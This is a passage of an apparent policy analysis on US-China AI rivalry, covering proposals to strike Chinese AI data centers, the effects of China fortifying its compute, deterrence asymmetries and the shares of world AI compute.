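A leader has less reason than a follower to fear the other's program. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by Hendrycks and two coauthors, describes a hypothetical in which the United States threatens Chinese data centers when China has taken the lead and is close to superintelligence. A follower that fortifies while well behind is not bidding for dominance in that sense. Protection would look more threatening if it came just as the follower was catching up.

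American analysts have nevertheless begun to discuss attacking first. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a think-tank report, recommends that the US government use a simulated crisis to work out when and how it could stop China from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs as well as humans on a wide variety of tasks. Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, wrote the report, and *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) covers his proposal. 华侨网 (2026), a Chinese-language news site in Canada, reports that Stokes's options include bombing the data centers that train and run a Chinese AGI, and that he wants American agencies to work out what intelligence would justify doing so. The site also quotes William Hartung, an American arms analyst, who warns that such strikes would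 risk war between two nuclear powers and calls it extremely reckless to attack over how China might later use its data centers.

The report recommends studying the question and is not American policy. CNAS also doubts that AGI is as central a goal in China as it is in Silicon Valley, and notes that AGI's arrival may be neither sudden nor observable. But Chinese planners will presumably see the report as a reason to protect their data centers, and American planners may then take that protection as a sign that China is closer to AGI than it seemed.

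Protection can also slow the program it protects, which partly offsets this danger. A leader that pauses to fortify loses some of its lead, while a follower that does so falls further behind and becomes less threatening. If burying everything reduced China's research to 40 percent of its normal speed for some years, the United States would gain much of what an attack could achieve without launching one, and would have little reason to interrupt the construction. Quick, cheap protection doesn't slow the program in this way, so it reassures the leader less, but it also leaves the leader less time to react.

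A trailing state also needs denial more, because its threats of punishment are weaker. The strike modelers consider a Chinese first strike on American compute almost infeasible. China would have to hit many more targets with forces less able to reach them, and it would damage the supply of Nvidia chips that its own program depends on. It could restrict rare earth exports, but the modelers think the United States could replace those more easily than China could replace advanced chips. American leaders might doubt a threat of nuclear retaliation for a conventional strike, because carrying it out would break China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, but they couldn't ignore it.

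The same imbalance makes an agreement to stay vulnerable a bad deal for China. The United States has about 72 percent of the world's AI compute and China about 10 percent. If each destroyed 80 percent of the other's, the United States would still have 14 percent of the original world total, more than China had before the attack, and could replace its losses much sooner. The ABM Treaty worked between two states that could each destroy the other. In return for leaving its data centers exposed, China could reasonably demand concessions such as access to chips or a limit on US compute. In May 2026 the two countries' leaders told their representatives to set up a channel for talks on AI, where such terms could be discussed.
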